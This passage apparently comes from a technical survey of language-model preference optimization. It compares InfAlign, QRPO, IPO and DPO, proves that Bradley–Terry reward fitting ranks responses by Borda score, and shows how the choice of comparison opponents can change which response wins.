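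Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, start from the fact that developers often sample several responses and return only the one with the highest reward. A policy that is optimal for single responses isn't optimal for this procedure. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample responses to each prompt from π_ref (100 in their experiments) and score them with a reward model.
2. Replace a response's reward with the share of these samples that it outscores, counting ties as half. This is its *calibrated reward*.
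3. Apply a function Φ to the calibrated reward and train the policy on the result with the usual KL penalty.

When Φ is the identity, this is the win-rate objective, with wins determined by the reward model. When Φ is the log, it is an objective that earlier work used to imitate best-of-N sampling. If the developer will return the best of four responses, Balashankar and colleagues recommend exp(10u), where u is the calibrated reward, because it magnifies differences between high values of u. If an attacker will resample until the model produces something harmful, the worst response matters, and −exp(−10u) magnifies differences between low values of u.

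Compared with the best existing methods, the win rate with best-of-4 selection rose by up to 3% on a helpfulness dataset and 8% on summaries. The worst-case win rate on a harmlessness dataset rose by up to 5%. The judge was a larger language model that agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are not strong evidence that people would notice an improvement.

Calibration is meant to remove differences in reward scale between prompts. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the rewards leaves the calibrated reward unchanged. In ΨPO's terms, the calibrated reward applies a step function to each preference probability before averaging, so a response gets a full win over any response that the reward model scores lower. The drawback is that calibrated rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt with enough distinct responses, so a prompt whose responses are all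 about equally good gets the same spread as one where some are excellent and others terrible.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses almost the same score to solve a computational problem. Fitting the closed-form policy to one response at a time requires the normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over responses from π_ref. DPO avoids Z by comparing two responses, but it learns only from differences in reward. Estimating Z directly is impractical for typical rewards. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, with normally distributed rewards and τ = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples.

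Their solution is to replace the reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of reference responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/τ) dt = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1).

The policy can then learn from the score of a single response. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an average pass rate of 32.7% with this method and 30.2% with DPO, up from 20.9% before training with either. This compares whole training methods, so it can't isolate the quantile's contribution.

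Matrenok and colleagues can also apply another function to the quantile and still compute Z. Their analysis suggests that the choice of function hardly affects the optimal policy when τ is small, although the log did slightly worse in preliminary experiments. They trained their best chat models with only one or three reference responses per prompt. With one, the estimated quantile is 1 if the response scores at least as high as a single draw from π_ref and 0 otherwise, so it is a very noisy estimate of the win rate.

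### Payoffs against an opponent that adapts

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the fixed μ with a second policy that tries to minimize the first policy's average Ψ(P). They ask whether the payoff has to be the raw preference probability, as in earlier work on this game. This also matters in practice because a learned preference model distorts the true probabilities, which acts like applying an unknown Ψ.

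They assume no ties and no KL penalty, and prove that the game always selects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for p above 1/2 and Ψ(p) < Ψ(1/2) for p below it. Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. In the medicine example, A is the solution under all four functions. Against an opponent that always plays A, B gets a losing payoff, and its win over the refusal doesn't count. The choice of Ψ could change the winner earlier only because the responses sampled from μ included refusals.

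If there is no Condorcet winner, Shi and colleagues want the policy to stay within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. For a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, this also requires Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that a win adds as much to the objective as the corresponding loss subtracts. The identity and the logit satisfy this condition, and the step keeps the policy within the Smith set despite its jump at 1/2. The log fails because losses subtract more than wins add. Some preference models in use also fail, because their predictions for the two orders of a pair don't add up to 1.

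## How identity preference optimization learns from labelled pairs

The KL-penalized win-rate objective has a closed-form solution, but nobody can compute it directly for a language model. The formula requires the win rate S(y) of every possible response and a normalizing constant that sums over all of them. A developer could estimate S with a separate model, then use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, as DPO does for a Bradley–Terry reward, so they derived a loss that trains the policy directly on labeled pairs.

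### From the closed form to a squared loss

Let ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) be the *log-ratio* of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. According to the closed form, the best policy π* has log-ratios

ℓ*(y) = S(y)/τ − log Z.

The constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one log-ratio from another:

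ℓ*(y) − ℓ*(y′) = (S(y) − S(y′))/τ.

Only π* satisfies this equation for every pair of responses. Azar and colleagues turn the equations into a least-squares problem by drawing y and y′ independently from μ and penalizing the squared error:

L(π) = E_{y,y′∼μ}[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (S(y) − S(y′))/τ)²].

L is never negative, and it is zero at π*. This is provably its only minimum, local or global, as long as μ, π_ref and the trained policy all give positive probability to the same set of responses.

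### Replacing the win rates with labels

L still contains S, which the data don't include. The data contain only labels. Let I be 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 if the annotator prefers y′. The next step replaces the whole difference S(y) − S(y′) with I:

E_{y,y′∼μ}[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − I/τ)²].

This looks wrong at first because the average of I for any particular pair is P(y ≻ y′), which usually differs from S(y) − S(y′). In the missed-dose example, P(A ≻ B) is 0.6, while S(A) − S(B) is −0.067.

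The replacement works only on average over all pairs. When we expand the two squares, the squared log-ratio gap is the same in both, and the squared targets don't depend on π. So the two losses differ by a constant as long as

E[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)) · I] = E[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)) · (S(y) − S(y′))].

We start with the left side. A given y beats a random y′ with probability S(y), so ℓ(y) · I averages to E[ℓ(y)S(y)]. A random y beats a given y′ with probability 1 − S(y′), so ℓ(y′) · I averages to E[ℓ(y′)(1 − S(y′))]. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, their difference is E[ℓ(y)(2S(y) − 1)].

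The right side expands into four terms. Two of them each equal E[ℓ(y)S(y)]. The other two multiply one response's log-ratio by the other's win rate, with a minus sign. Because the draws are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages. The average win rate under μ is 1/2, so each of these two terms equals −E[ℓ(y)]/2. The total is again E[ℓ(y)(2S(y) − 1)].

In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out that this equality depends on the sampling scheme and on the reward being a win rate. The equality generally fails for other rewards.

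One simplification remains. Each labeled pair can enter the loss twice, once with the preferred response y_w first and I = 1, and once with the rejected response y_l first and I = 0. If h = ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l), the average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, so the final IPO loss is the average over the dataset of

(ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

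Training regresses the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses onto a single number, 1/(2τ), which is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 5 at τ = 0.1.

### What a single target does to strong and weak preferences

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for using the same target for every pair. The target exaggerates the difference when people only slightly prefer one response and understates it when they strongly prefer one.

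Labels on the same pair can disagree. If a share P of annotators prefers y to y′, some labels have a target of +1/(2τ) and the rest −1/(2τ), and the best gap for that pair alone is (P − 1/2)/τ. A 60–40 split then gives a fifth of the gap that a unanimous preference would.

In the medicine example with τ = 0.1, the target gaps for the pairs taken separately are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C, and 5 for B over C. No policy can achieve all three, because the first and last together would put A 6 above C, not 1. With uniform μ, the least-squares compromise has log-ratios of 0.67 for A, 1.33 for B and −2 for C, up to a shared constant. B ends up above A even though 60% of the labels on that pair favor A. With a uniform π_ref, the resulting policy produces B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%, matching the closed form.

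The criticism is stronger when each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to fit every label separately. The model then learns the same gap for a nearly even preference as for a unanimous one.

### Tests with two and three responses

With two responses and a unanimous preference, the IPO loss is zero when the log-ratio gap is 1/(2τ), which matches the probability σ(0.5/τ) from the closed form in the previous section. DPO's loss, −log σ(τ · gap), keeps falling as the gap grows, so its optimum doesn't depend on τ.

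Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on sampled preferences. Each policy had three adjustable numbers, one for each of the responses y_a, y_b and y_c. They ran 18,000 optimization steps for each setting and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

The first dataset had three labels that form a consistent ranking: y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c, and y_a beats y_c. DPO converged to giving y_a every time at every τ tested, while IPO kept the policy close to uniform when τ was large. We can calculate that IPO's exact solution has log-ratios of 1/(3τ), 0 and −1/(3τ) for y_a, y_b and y_c, so the policy gives these responses 45%, 32% and 23% of the time at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

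In the second experiment, one response, y_c, never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushed the probability of y_c to zero at every τ, whereas under IPO the probability depended on τ. The dataset they print can't produce this result. It contains only two labels, one for y_a over y_b and one for y_b over y_a, so neither method's loss depends on the probability of y_c. The dataset they used probably also included a comparison that y_c lost. If it had one more label, for y_b over y_c, for example, DPO would drive the probability of y_c to zero, and IPO would set it to 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1.

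The point matters for real data, where many responses appear only once and about half of those lose. But the paper has no experiments with language models.

### Pairs from different models, or the best and worst of several

In many preference datasets, the two responses to a prompt aren't independent draws from one distribution. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for instance, they come from different models.

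This can change which response the fitted policy gives most often. In the medicine example, suppose one model always gives the cautious answer, B, and the other gives the direct answer, A, or the refusal, C, with equal probability. The data then contain no comparisons of A with C, so a policy can meet both remaining targets exactly. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform π_ref, that policy gives A 73% of the time. But if μ is the pooled output of the two models, B has the higher win rate, 0.600 to A's 0.575. The fitted policy is the right one for an opponent that always answers B, even though nobody chose that opponent.

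Selecting the best and worst of several responses can distort the data even more. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the developer keeps only each annotator's top and bottom responses as a pair. The first group contributes wins for A over C, and the second contributes wins for B over A. Every recorded comparison between A and B favors B, although most annotators prefer A. At τ = 0.1 the policy gives B 99.3% of the time, compared with 65% when the pairs come from independent uniform draws.

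*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) contains a repair for developers who know which μ they want. They can draw the pair y and y′ from any sampling policy, draw a third response y″ from μ, and ask annotators to compare both y and y′ with y″. The target for the log-ratio gap becomes

(I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″))/τ,

which averages to (S(y) − S(y′))/τ for each pair separately. The method therefore doesn't rely on errors canceling across pairs. It costs three responses and two comparisons per training example, and a dataset of isolated pairs can't supply these.

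Calandriello and colleagues instead draw both responses from the current policy throughout training and have a preference model label them. They prove that the policy minimizing this *online IPO* loss is the Nash equilibrium of a KL-penalized game between two policies, so it is no longer the best policy against a fixed μ.

### Responses that the data never contain

The proof that IPO has a single minimum also requires μ to cover every response that π_ref can give. Azar and colleagues give an example where π_ref is uniform over y₁, y₂ and y₃, but μ gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The loss then depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), so any policy with the right ratio minimizes it, including one that gives y₃ 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that μ gives every response some probability.

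That assumption doesn't help much with a finite dataset. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, while the dataset may contain only two responses per prompt. The loss then determines how the policy divides probability between those two, but not how much they get in total. The rest depends on the starting model and on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

### Why a lower loss can come with a lower win rate

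Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 45% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and gibberish 10%, and the only labeled pair has the good answer beating the mediocre one. Training changes these probabilities to 20%, 1% and 79%. The good answer is now 20 times as likely as the mediocre one, so the log-ratio gap has risen from 0 to 3.0. At τ = 0.1, the IPO loss falls from 25 to about 4, and DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. But both parts of the win-rate objective have become worse. The win rate has fallen because the model now mostly produces gibberish, and the KL divergence from the starting model has risen from 0 to 1.4.

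Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why this can happen with DPO, IPO and similar losses. First, a fixed dataset doesn't weight responses by how often the current policy gives them. Second, the loss measures how well the policy's log-ratios match a target, not how often people prefer its responses. The second reason applies even if the developer keeps collecting fresh samples from the policy.

For IPO, a little algebra makes both reasons concrete. With ideal data, the loss equals

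2 · Var_{y∼μ}[log(π(y)/π*(y))]

plus a constant, where Var is the variance. The amount by which the policy falls short of the best possible value of the win-rate objective is

τ · E_{y∼π}[log(π(y)/π*(y))].

Both are zero at π*, which trained language models never reach exactly. For any other policy π, one is a variance over responses from μ and the other is an average over responses from π, so they can rank two such policies in opposite orders.

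Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observed the mismatch while training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The win rate, measured by a GPT-4 judge on 500 responses, rose early in training and then declined while the loss on held-out data was still falling. A developer who watched only for a rise in held-out loss, the usual sign of overfitting, would have missed the decline. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by their measured win rate instead of their loss. They recommend the same for IPO, although the experiment by Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO.

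### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of labeled pairs for which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Widely used open preference-trained models scored below 60% on most of the common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53–54% after an adjustment for response length. Perfect optimization of the DPO or RLHF objective would typically have given 93–99% without the adjustment. In the researchers' own DPO runs, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest.

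For IPO, they prove that a pair can remain in the wrong order at zero loss. The loss targets a gap measured relative to π_ref, so training to zero loss multiplies π_ref's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by exp(1/(2τ)). If π_ref favors the rejected response by more than this factor, that response remains more likely after training. The factor is about 148 at τ = 0.1, which is small for whole responses. For example, 100 extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make a response about 10³⁰ times less likely.

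This seems like a weak objection to IPO as a way of raising win rate. The KL penalty is supposed to keep some of the starting model's habits, and the probability of one exact text is a poor guide to how often a model gives answers of that quality. Chen, Malladi and colleagues themselves don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. As a possible fix, they suggest setting a different target for each pair according to how strongly the starting model favors the rejected response.

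### Regularization that treats every prompt alike

At the start of training, every log-ratio gap is zero, but IPO's target is 1/(2τ). In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that this mismatch moves the policy even on prompts where the starting model was already ideal. They prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that a broad class of losses including IPO and DPO can't improve the policy on prompts where the starting model does badly without making it worse on prompts where that model was ideal.

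The objective itself causes this, not just the loss. The closed form multiplies π_ref by exp(S/τ) on every prompt, even where π_ref is already good. Repeating the procedure with the trained model as the new π_ref will therefore sharpen the policy again.

How serious this is depends on the goal. Hu, Kong and colleagues repeated the three-response test with preferences that follow a Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They want a policy that gives the responses in these proportions, and their own method, EXPO, does this when the penalty is tiny (τ = 0.00001). IPO and DPO both give the first response every time, which is a failure if the goal is diversity but correct if the goal is the highest win rate.

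In practice, developers often stop training early or add weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small. But the derivations of DPO and IPO assume that training can reach any policy. Hu, He and Wipf prove that such constraints can make DPO's solution differ from that of RLHF, and they suggest that IPO may have a similar problem. In a small test, strengthening the weight decay considerably increased the distance between the DPO and RLHF policies.

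### Results on language models

The evidence that IPO works better than DPO in practice is mixed. Hu, Kong and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on IMDb film reviews, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the data. EXPO had a higher win rate than both IPO and DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares several methods head to head on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper's method, which also learns from numerical ratings, did well against every alternative, and IPO was one of the stronger competitors when the starting model was Llama.

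In the most controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with the same code and data and changed only the algorithm. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Li measured the share of new problems each model solved.

| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
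|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |

IPO is slightly ahead of DPO at the two smaller model sizes and behind at the largest. Li doesn't report how much IPO's results vary across seeds at 7 billion parameters, so the gap there could be partly noise. In a separate test at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds per method, none of 19 alternatives, including IPO, was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons.

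These results don't test the main theoretical argument for IPO, because they measure math accuracy rather than win rate, and questions with correct answers leave little room for the disagreement between annotators that IPO handles differently from DPO. But they suggest that replacing DPO's loss with IPO's is unlikely to matter much on this kind of task. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 points for model size.

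## Why fitting a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score

IPO and DPO may perform similarly because they rank responses the same way. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward. Under idealized conditions, that reward ranks responses by Borda score, even when the Bradley–Terry model is badly wrong.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that both responses in every pair are independent draws from μ, that labels are unlimited, and that each response has its own freely adjustable reward. The average Bradley–Terry loss for a prompt is then

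L(r) = −E_{y,y′∼μ}[P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))].

The theorem is that if finite rewards r* minimize this loss, then for any two responses y and y′ that μ can produce, r*(y) > r*(y′) exactly when S(y) > S(y′). Halpern and colleagues give a short two-step proof.

The first step sets the derivative of the loss to zero. Take a response y and an opponent z, let P be the true probability that y beats z, and let s = σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the model's prediction. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so raising r(y) changes this pair's loss at the rate −P(1 − s) + (1 − P)s, which simplifies to s − P. Averaging over opponents gives

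∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · E_{z∼μ}[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every y, so

E_{z∼μ}[σ(r*(y) − r*(z))] = S(y).

The fitted model therefore predicts the correct average win rate for every response, though it can still mispredict every individual pair if each response's errors average to zero.

For the second step, let F(t) = E_{z∼μ}[σ(t − r*(z))], the average win rate the model predicts for a response with reward t. F is strictly increasing because a higher reward raises the predicted chance of beating each opponent. By the first step, S(y) = F(r*(y)) for every response y, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

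Neither step assumes that P follows the Bradley–Terry model.

### A fit that gets the majority wrong

In the missed-dose example with uniform μ, the fitted rewards are about 0 for the refusal (C), 1.24 for the direct answer (A) and 1.55 for the cautious answer (B). The model's predictions are all about 18 percentage points off:

| | Data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
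| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model underestimates A's probability of beating B and overestimates its probability of beating C by the same amount, so A's average win probability is correct. The errors also cancel for B and C. More data wouldn't remove these errors, since the fit already uses the exact probabilities.

Everyone prefers B to C, yet the reward gap between them is finite, because an infinite gap would put A infinitely far from B or C, which is inconsistent with A winning 60% of the time against each. Under ΨPO with the logit, nothing keeps the gap finite. So when the Bradley–Terry model fails, RLHF belongs instead with the methods that compute the average win rate first and then apply an increasing function to it, in this case the inverse of F.

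### From chess ratings to hidden context

The first step of the proof is about as old as the model and appears in Zermelo's work on tournaments, where it means that each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. Halpern and colleagues trace it through Bradley and Terry (1952), Ford (1957), Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983), who all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the version closest to the modern theorem.

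Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar results in machine learning in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied the theorem to RLHF to study what a reward model learns when labels depend on hidden context, such as the annotator's identity. Preferences that depend on hidden context may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, but the fitted reward still ranks responses by Borda score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility, then under a mild further condition, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average utility. If hidden context affects some responses more than others, the fitted reward's ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

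Their synthetic experiment tests such a case. Each response is a number a between 0 and 1, and the hidden context is a fair coin flip. A response below 0.8 has utility a regardless of the coin flip, while a response of 0.8 or more has utility 2a on heads and 0 on tails. Every response therefore has average utility a, so a method that recovered average utility would rank a = 1 first.

By contrast, when opponents are drawn uniformly, the Borda score is a + 0.1 for a < 0.8 and (a + 0.1)/2 for a ≥ 0.8. It rises towards 0.9, drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at a = 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned utilities closely matched the Borda score and diverged from average utility. They show this in a plot and don't report a measure of error, but the two predictions are far enough apart to tell which one the learned utilities match.

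### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness

The same researchers also trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They tested these models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe response and a harmful one.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
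|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two, as expected if it averages the two criteria. This is much weaker evidence for the theorem than the synthetic experiment, because many other ways of combining the criteria would also produce a result in between.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each response. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that response. In their better version, scoring responses by the bottom 1% of the range instead of the average cut the share of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the standard pooled model's. The method doesn't require knowing which criterion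 produced each label.

### When labels are scarce or one-sided

Real datasets violate all of the theorem's conditions to some extent. Azar and colleagues tested the effect of scarce labels using 1,000 responses that people like equally. Every Borda score is 1/2 and π_ref is uniform, so the right policy is uniform at any τ. But the training data contained 1,000 random labels, so each response appeared in about two comparisons on average, and many had only wins or only losses. DPO concentrated on a few of the responses with only wins and pushed some of those with only losses to a probability of about e^(−57). Raising τ did little to stop this. IPO also departed from the uniform policy when τ was small, but came close to it as τ grew.

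This test also violates the condition that the optimum is finite. If one group of responses wins every recorded comparison with the rest, raising that whole group's rewards always lowers the loss, so no finite rewards minimize it. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards. They prove that when developers sample pairs uniformly, the ranking still follows the Borda score exactly. With a non-uniform μ, the penalty pulls the rewards of rare responses towards zero more strongly than those of common ones, which can change the ranking.

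### When some pairs meet more often than others

The theorem also needs every response to face the same mix of opponents, which independent sampling guarantees. For the general case, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) rewrites the loss as a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences between the true preference probability and the model's. Each pair has one divergence, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. When no rewards can fit every pair, the model therefore fits the common pairs better.

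Suppose annotators in the medicine example compare A with B 2.5 times as often as they compare either with C. The fitted reward then puts A slightly ahead of B. But if we draw opponents from the pool of all responses in the data, B has the higher win rate, 0.572 to A's 0.561.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case where the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly. A developer draws every winning response from a "good" model and every losing response, independently, from a "bad" one. The fitted reward for y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and bad models produce y. Here the reward model has learned to tell which model wrote a response, so a perfect fit doesn't show that a reward model has learned what people prefer.

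### A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

If every response has its own reward and annotators rank responses consistently, the fitted reward is higher for y than for y′ whenever every annotator prefers y to y′. Each annotator then also prefers y to everything they rank below y′, so y has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model can't adjust each response's reward separately, because all the rewards depend on the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, where each response has a fixed list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer. They prove that with the Bradley–Terry loss, and with a broad class of other convex losses, the fitted reward can rank y′ above y even though every annotator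 prefers y. This can happen even when each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, and when the data include every annotator's judgment of every pair.

A small version of their construction has two features and four responses:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0 |
| N | −0.01 | 0.012 |

Seventy percent of annotators want the sum of the two features to be high, so they rank the responses K, L, N, M from best to worst. The other 30% want the first feature to be low and rank them N, M, L, K. Everyone prefers N to M, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the features weights of about 0.41 and 0.25, which makes N's reward (−0.001) slightly lower than M's (0).

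The weights come out this way because the other five comparisons involve much larger feature differences and so influence the loss much more. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Disagreement between annotators keeps the weights from growing without limit, and the fit prioritizes common comparisons and those between very different responses.

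The reversal hardly matters in this example because M and N are nearly identical and so are their rewards. The gap in reward can be much larger if the data rarely include one of the responses. If N's features were −1 and 1.2, everyone would still prefer N to M. But if N almost never appeared in the data, the comparisons between K, L and M would set the weights to about 0.58 and 0, and N's reward would be 0.58 below M's.

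Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can still fail this way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. But their counterexamples use more responses as the model gets more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Developers also usually train much more of the network than its last layer, and Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case. These theorems show that unanimity isn't guaranteed, but they give little indication of how often large reward models violate it.

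Several repairs are possible. Ge and colleagues design a voting rule for linear rewards that always respects unanimity, but it isn't a simple loss that developers could add to existing training code. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. Real comparisons won't meet this condition, but developers could get closer to it by choosing or reweighting pairs.

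### What separates DPO from IPO

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as the reward loss has a minimizer, so the theorem also covers DPO. Chen and colleagues derive the same win-rate condition for DPO directly.

The log-ratios ℓ(y) of the two optimal policies are, up to a constant,

- IPO: S(y)/τ
- DPO: F⁻¹(S(y))/τ

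Both increase with S, so DPO and IPO favor responses in the same order, relative to π_ref. As τ approaches zero, RLHF, DPO and IPO all converge on the response with the highest Borda score among those π_ref can produce, assuming there is no tie.

With a penalty, the size of the gaps matters too. The simplest case has two responses and uniform μ:

| P(y ≻ y′) | Gap in Borda score (IPO) | Gap in reward (DPO) | Ratio |
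|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

For mild preferences, the reward gap is about four times the Borda gap, because the logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero. DPO then gives roughly the same policy as IPO with a quarter of DPO's τ. Only lopsided preferences create a difference between the two policies that no single change of τ can remove.

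The medicine example is a mild case, even though it has one unanimous preference. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform π_ref, DPO gives B 95% of the time and A 5%, compared with 65% and 33% under IPO. But DPO at τ = 0.46 gives almost exactly the IPO policy. The difference between the two methods in experiments that use the same τ for both is therefore partly the difference between a weak penalty and a strong one.

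### The four-response example again

The theorem helps to narrow down what happened in the four-response experiment of Azar and colleagues, where IPO chose y₄ but DPO chose y₁, which usually beats y₂ and usually loses to the other two. With uniform μ, the scores are:

| | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.4975 | 0.52 |
| y₂ | 0.3775 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0.4375 | 0.26 |
| y₄ | 0.6875 | 1.37 |

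DPO should therefore favor y₄ too, and more strongly than IPO does. At τ = 0.1, with the experiment's uniform π_ref, the exact optimum produces y₄ more than 99.9% of the time under DPO and 78% of the time under IPO.

A non-uniform μ can't explain the result by itself. For y₁ to have a higher Borda score than y₄, y₂ would have to make up more than half of the opponents, and then IPO would choose y₁ as well. Stopping training too early is also an unlikely cause. If the policy starts out uniform and pairs are drawn uniformly, the first gradient for each response is proportional to S(y) − 1/2, so y₄ is ahead from the beginning.

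The remaining possible explanation is the sample of comparisons. Azar and colleagues don't say how they drew it for this experiment, but their three-response tests used only two or three labels. If they also used a small sample here, y₁ may never have lost a recorded comparison. DPO's reward for y₁ would then have no finite optimum, while IPO's target would stay finite. Uneven sampling of pairs could also produce the reported result, but only if y₁ and y₂ were compared about 22 times as often as any other pair.

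## How the choice of opponents decides which response wins

A response's Borda score depends on its opponents as well as on what people prefer. For any two responses y and y′,

S(y) − S(y′) = Σ_z μ(z) · [P(y ≻ z) − P(y′ ≻ z)].

The difference in brackets is how much better y does than y′ against the same opponent z, as judged by the annotators. The developer sets the weight μ(z) by choosing where the opponents come from.

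### The 20% threshold

In the missed-dose example, the direct answer (A) does better than the cautious answer (B) by 0.1 when the opponent is A or B, and worse by 0.4 when the opponent is the refusal (C). So

S(B) − S(A) = 0.4 · μ(C) − 0.1 · (1 − μ(C)) = 0.5 · μ(C) − 0.1.

B wins if refusals make up more than 20% of the opponents, and A wins if they make up less. The table below splits the remaining opponents evenly between A and B, and the last two columns assume a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1.

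| Refusals among opponents | S(A) | S(B) | Policy gives A | Policy gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.550 | 0.450 | 72% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | 61% | 37% |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | 49% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.725 | 18% | 80% |

In every row, 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

The opponents can also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose people have the same preferences among the answers to two medical questions, but the model that supplies the opponents refuses the first question 10% of the time and the second 30%, perhaps because the second mentions a drug that sounds more dangerous. The objective then favors the direct answer to the first question and the cautious answer to the second. It's hard to see why that model's refusal rate should affect which answer wins.

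The share of refusals among the opponents that B needs in order to win falls as the majority for A narrows. Suppose a share 1/2 + δ of annotators prefers A to each rival, and everyone still prefers B to the refusal, C. Then S(B) − S(A) = μ(C)/2 − δ, so B wins when refusals make up more than 2δ of the opponents. If the majority for A is 51%, that threshold is only 2%.

### Can some choice of opponents guarantee the right ranking?

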